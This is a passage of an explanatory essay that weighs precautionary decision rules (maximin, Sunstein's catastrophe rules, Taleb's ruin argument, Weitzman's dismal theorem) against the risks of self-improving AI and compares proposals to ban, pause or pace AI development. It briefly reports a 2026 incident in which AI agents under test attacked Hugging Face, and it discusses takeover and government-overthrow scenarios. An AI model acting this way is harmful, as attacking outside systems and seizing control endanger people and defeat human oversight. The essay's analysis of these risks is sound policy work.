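In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower use. Adapting conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice, he argued that maximin is reasonable when all of these hold:

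1. People lack information about the probabilities, or have good reason to distrust what they have.
2. They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Self-improving AI meets the third condition most easily, since nearly everyone finds human extinction unacceptable. On the fourth condition, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, points to the 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). However, the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.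 The incident makes a takeover more realistic, but these are large differences.

People dispute whether the first condition holds. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call both figures guesses, but someone may trust a range without trusting any single number in it.

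Suppose a decision-maker is sure that building advanced AI now carries a risk of catastrophe between 1% and 50%, and that ten years of preparation would lower the top of that range to 10%. She scores a catastrophe as 0, life without advanced AI as 1, success after the delay as 9 and success now as 10.

| Option | Worst outcome | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
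| Prepare, then build | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Never build | 1 | 1 |

Maximin ignores what she knows about the risk, and under it she should never build. The related rule gamma-maximin uses that knowledge. Under it she compares the options' expected values at the least favourable probability in her range, and so should prepare and then build. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts both among the conservative rules that express precaution.

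The rules disagree here because she doesn't meet Gardiner's second condition. If success were worth only 1.1 now and 1.05 after the delay, never building would be best under both rules. But many people expect far more from AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. A patient in that position cares a great deal about gains above the present level.

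The table also sets the worst outcome of never building too high. Nuclear war or an engineered disease could realistically kill everybody in a world without advanced AI, so never building also has a worst outcome of 0, and maximin ranks the three options equally.

*There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's search for a single rule. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that they can't be ranked from weaker to stronger or captured in one formula. For instance, a ship's crew in fog may slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn. AI companies similarly test their models, monitor them and restrict who can use them. But a captain also has to decide whether to leave harbour, and a list of good practices at sea doesn't help much with that decision.

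### Sunstein's rule for catastrophes

The tie in the table illustrates a more general problem. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls the strong version of the principle "literally paralyzing", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Releasing an AI model that finds software flaws might help criminals break into hospitals' computer systems, but withholding it might leave those systems with flaws that criminals find by other means. A rule that forbids any activity nobody has shown to be safe would forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

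Sunstein does not oppose all precaution. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he accepts that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do with terrorism. He later named this idea in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), which calls for precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. He bases the principle on three considerations, which apply unevenly to AI.

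First, people sometimes overlook how large the expected loss from a small chance of catastrophe can be. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 5% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of the people alive. At today's population, that is at least 40 million expected deaths.

Politicians may also delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and brings benefits only in the distant future. This concern applies more to climate change, Sunstein's main example, than to AI. Christiano thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, in which case today's politicians would benefit from their own precautions.

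Sunstein's last consideration is the difference between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. The case for guarding against the worst case is stronger under uncertainty. The dispute over Gardiner's first condition is also about how far AI is a matter of uncertainty rather than risk.

Sunstein has a separate rule for irreversible harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he suggests that regulators who don't know how large or likely such a harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Christiano's advice has this form. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down much more sharply later, when it matters most. They would give up some progress in the meantime, which is worthwhile only if they could recognise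 when to slow down sharply and would do it even with competitors close behind.

### The argument from ruin

Sunstein's rules allow for weighing costs. The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb and four colleagues propose a much stricter rule in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014). They restrict the principle to ruin, which is harm that spreads through a whole system and leaves it no way to recover. They would forbid an action suspected of risking ruin unless scientists were nearly certain it was safe, and its proponents would have to supply the evidence.

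Part of their case is arithmetic. If an action has a probability *p* of causing ruin, the probability of ruin after *n* repetitions is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each time it is taken, the chance of ruin at some point is 63% after 10,000 repetitions and over 99% after 50,000. Each repetition looks as reasonable as the last, so someone who accepts one has no obvious place to stop. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

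Each new AI model could be one of these repetitions. If every model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, the chance of survival would fall to about half after 700 models. But ruin is inevitable only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the first model carried a 10% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 19% however many models people built. Better safety methods might reduce the risk this way, though growing capability might raise it.

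Risk also accumulates if humanity refuses to build AI, because other dangers recur every year. At a combined risk of 0.1% a year, they would have a 50% chance of destroying humanity within about 700 years.

The other part of the case is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and any probability of it above zero outweighs every possible gain, because gains are finite. Like other arguments from infinite stakes, this would also rule out ordinary actions, since they too have some tiny chance of leading to ruin. Taleb and colleagues answer that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years, so the risk from these is practically zero. That is sensible, but it requires dropping the claim that any probability above zero is enough. It also doesn't explain why preventing some other ruin would be only a finite gain.

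Without the infinities, the rule still describes dangers that deserve special care, and self-improving AI fits most of that description. People engineer it, copies of it can spread across the world through connected computers, and extinction would be permanent. Taleb and colleagues exclude nuclear power because they think its harms are comparatively limited and better understood. They include genetically modified crops, a verdict many biologists reject. The rule therefore depends heavily on someone's judgement of which harms can spread without limit.

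### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have reached a similar result from uncertainty about how bad the worst cases could be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman presented his "dismal theorem", which holds that under certain conditions the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe has no upper limit.

If extra consumption loses its value as fast as it does in Jones's calculations with γ at 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra loaf of bread worth four times as much. Suppose that a catastrophe will halve consumption *n* times with probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. The expected value of a loaf stored for the future, compared with a loaf today, is

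½ × 4 + ¼ × 16 + ⅛ × 64 + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + … = ∞

On these assumptions, society should give up nearly everything now to have a little more in the future. If the probability of *n* halvings is instead 1/2<sup>*n*²</sup>, the worst cases contribute almost nothing:

½ × 4 + 1/16 × 16 + 1/512 × 64 + … = 2 + 1 + ⅛ + … ≈ 3.1

The result therefore depends on how fast probabilities fall as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman argues that limited knowledge makes them fall more slowly. If someone knows the mean and spread of a bell curve exactly, she should give a value more than five standard deviations above the mean a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate both from five measurements, the probability is roughly 1 in 200, because the true spread may be much larger than her sample suggests.

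In reply, William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, grants that the choice of distribution matters a great deal, but finds that the theorem's conditions are limited and often don't hold. Elsewhere he attributes the infinite loss to fat tails combined with unlimited exposure. If nobody could survive more than ten halvings, for example, the first sum would stop there and come to 2,046. Weitzman can answer that if it stopped after twenty, it would come to about 2.1 million, so the total is finite but still depends on where one puts the worst case.

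*Testing the dismal theorem* examines whether estimates of the damage from emitting carbon dioxide have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply. In two of three widely used climate-economy models, they don't. In the third, they do at low discount rates with most estimation methods, and previously published estimates give the theorem qualified support. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities, and the basic idea survives. If nobody can say how bad the worst case is, that uncertainty may matter more than the most likely outcome.

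Feedback produces fat tails in climate change in much the same way as in AI. When the planet warms, ice melts, darker ground absorbs more sunlight, and the planet warms further. If each degree of warming causes a further *f* degrees, one initial degree leads to a total of 1/(1 − *f*) degrees, which is 2 if *f* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 1,000 if it is 0.999. Weitzman points out that even an infinitesimal probability of *f* being near 1 can produce a fat tail.

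Self-improvement could follow the same formula if each round added *f* times as much capability as the last. Someone who thought every value of *f* between 0 and 1 equally likely would have to give the total a 1/*N* chance of exceeding any number *N*. The expected total would then be infinite, like the expected payoff of the St. Petersburg game, even though every value of *f* she considers gives a finite total.

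The theorem also needs unlimited exposure to loss. The parallel with AI is weaker here, because an unlimited loss would require either a future of unlimited value to lose or misery without end. The theorem also favours caution because, when γ is above 1, growing richer can't raise utility past a ceiling but growing poorer can lower it indefinitely, so a fat tail of good outcomes adds little to expected utility. If someone placed no limit on the value of a good future, they could face infinite expected gains as well as infinite expected losses, and expected utility would not settle whether to be cautious.

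### Plausible threats and proportionate measures

A strong precautionary rule that covers any possible harm applies to every option. AI could destroy humanity, but a ban on AI could also provoke a war that does. The usual fix is to apply the rule only to plausible harms. According to Hopster, all scholars who work on the principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy.

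Unlike probability discounting, this threshold doesn't require a numerical probability. One can ask whether the harm could come about in a known way and whether anyone has observed parts of it. The mugger's magic powers fail both tests. Self-improving AI does better, since AI already takes part in AI research and AI agents have broken into other people's computers. Nobody has observed self-improvement carrying AI far beyond human ability, so that part rests on argument. Such judgements can also be wrong, as Fermi's was when he called a chain reaction a remote possibility.

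A precautionary principle limited to plausible harms can still rule out every option, because precautions can plausibly cause harm too. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that enforcing a ban might give a few governments or companies control of the only powerful AI. Delay might also deprive patients of a cure.

Defenders of precaution therefore add proportionality. One common form requires people to apply the same standard of evidence to the harms of a precaution as to the harm it prevents, and to choose the least burdensome measure that gives the protection they want. The first requirement stops either side from winning the argument just by naming a frightening possibility. The second favours a short delay over a ban if the delay would be enough.

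If AI medicine would prevent a tenth of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, delaying AI by six weeks would result in about 714,000 more deaths, and delaying it by a year would result in about 6.2 million. If we count only the eight billion people now alive and treat all deaths equally, the six-week delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 11,000, and the one-year delay when it lowers the risk by more than 1 in 1,300. Someone who can't tell whether each delay would lower the risk by 1 in 100 or 1 in 5,000 should still accept the six-week delay, but doesn't know enough to decide about the one-year delay.

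Proportionality thus requires estimates of probability, though these are often rough. A strict follower of the precautionary principle could refuse to use them and always choose the option with the lower chance of catastrophe. This policy is timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because it gives up any gain, however large, to avoid a one-in-a-billion increase in risk. Stewart discusses the philosopher Martin Peterson's argument that the precautionary principle, once made precise, conflicts with other principles of rational choice.

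### Proposals to stop, pace or adapt

The main proposals for advanced AI address similar harms, above all loss of human control, but differ in when they apply and what they require.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | No consensus that superintelligence would be safe | A ban until there is such a consensus and strong public support |
| US bill of September 2026 | Nothing further | A permanent ban |
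| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Inadequate safeguards, if the company has a significant lead | A pause |
| Amodei's outline for a law | A more advanced model | Tests, and a wait before it helps to build its successor |
| OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 | A model reaching the next capability threshold | Proof of safeguards before going further |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience | Nothing further | Measures that help whatever AI turns out to do |

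The October 2025 statement was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology. It is a strong precautionary principle, but it leaves open the possibility of permitting superintelligence, because scientists could in theory reach a consensus. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently, so even proof that a system was safe would not make it legal. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

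The ban covers any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily do so after modification. Regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough abilities had become unacceptable, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’* points out. The bill's chances may have improved, since Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress that month. President Trump, however, has dismissed calls for regulation.

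Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to all such plans. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This reverses the burden of proof in the October 2025 statement, because development goes ahead unless the developer becomes convinced that safety is impossible.

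In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a group of researchers reply to him in detail on feasibility. They propose that countries stop making chips that can train new frontier models while still producing chips that can only run approved ones. A single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to hide. Anyone trying to train a model well beyond the present frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The researchers think a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

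This plan also comes closer than a general ban to meeting Gardiner's second condition, because people would keep the benefits of existing AI, though they would lose whatever only better models could provide. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that this loss might be permanent, because investors would leave and progress would be hard to restart. On that view, never developing superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The evidence that AI development might not recover from a pause is mostly investors' nervousness.

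Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it was well ahead of its competitors. The change replaces a strict rule with one that depends on whether pausing would work, since a careless rival may finish first if Anthropic stops. But every company in a close race can reason this way, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

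Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposes binding all AI companies by law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that, under his outline, governments could block models that fail independent tests, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer.

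A fixed wait between generations of AI would slow self-improvement most when it was fastest. A 14-day wait would make a 90-day cycle about 16% longer, but it would more than double a ten-day cycle. It would also limit the number of generations that could each help build the next to 26 a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. Capability therefore could not reach infinity in a finite time, the way it does in the equation when *p* is above 1. But each generation could still be a large step, and nobody has shown that two weeks is long enough to find out whether a model is safe.

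Häggström, who criticised Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence, had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's original plan to slowing down to 50. After the figure of 14 days per generation appeared, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been more accurate. On what he considers an optimistic assumption, self-improvement would need six more generations once it takes off, so the waits would add 84 days in total. He advises stopping the car, which is right if nobody can see the edge in time at any speed. If driving slowly gave enough warning, slowing down would be a reasonable precaution.

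Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that anyone would get such a warning. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models one by one might give companies a stamp of approval while they continue to act dangerously. The policy researcher Charlie Bullock objects that Anthropic has so far lobbied for only one federal bill, which contained none of the measures Amodei describes.

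OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. This applies the strong precautionary principle one step at a time, which makes the burden of proof easier to meet because a developer has to show only that the next step is safe.

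The thresholds are difficult to set. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI suggests basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in how reliably they obey instructions. OpenAI also says that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. It thus treats losing control as a harm that no benefit could justify, as Taleb treats ruin.

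Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that safety depends mainly on holding back the most capable models. They want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. They think most defences belong where attackers would use AI. Email services, for example, should catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. This is the weak version of precaution, which holds that uncertainty justifies neither neglecting cheap, useful measures nor imposing restrictions.

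These measures also don't concentrate power, as a ban might. But resilience helps least in the case Yudkowsky told designers to assume, where nobody can recover from the first serious failure.
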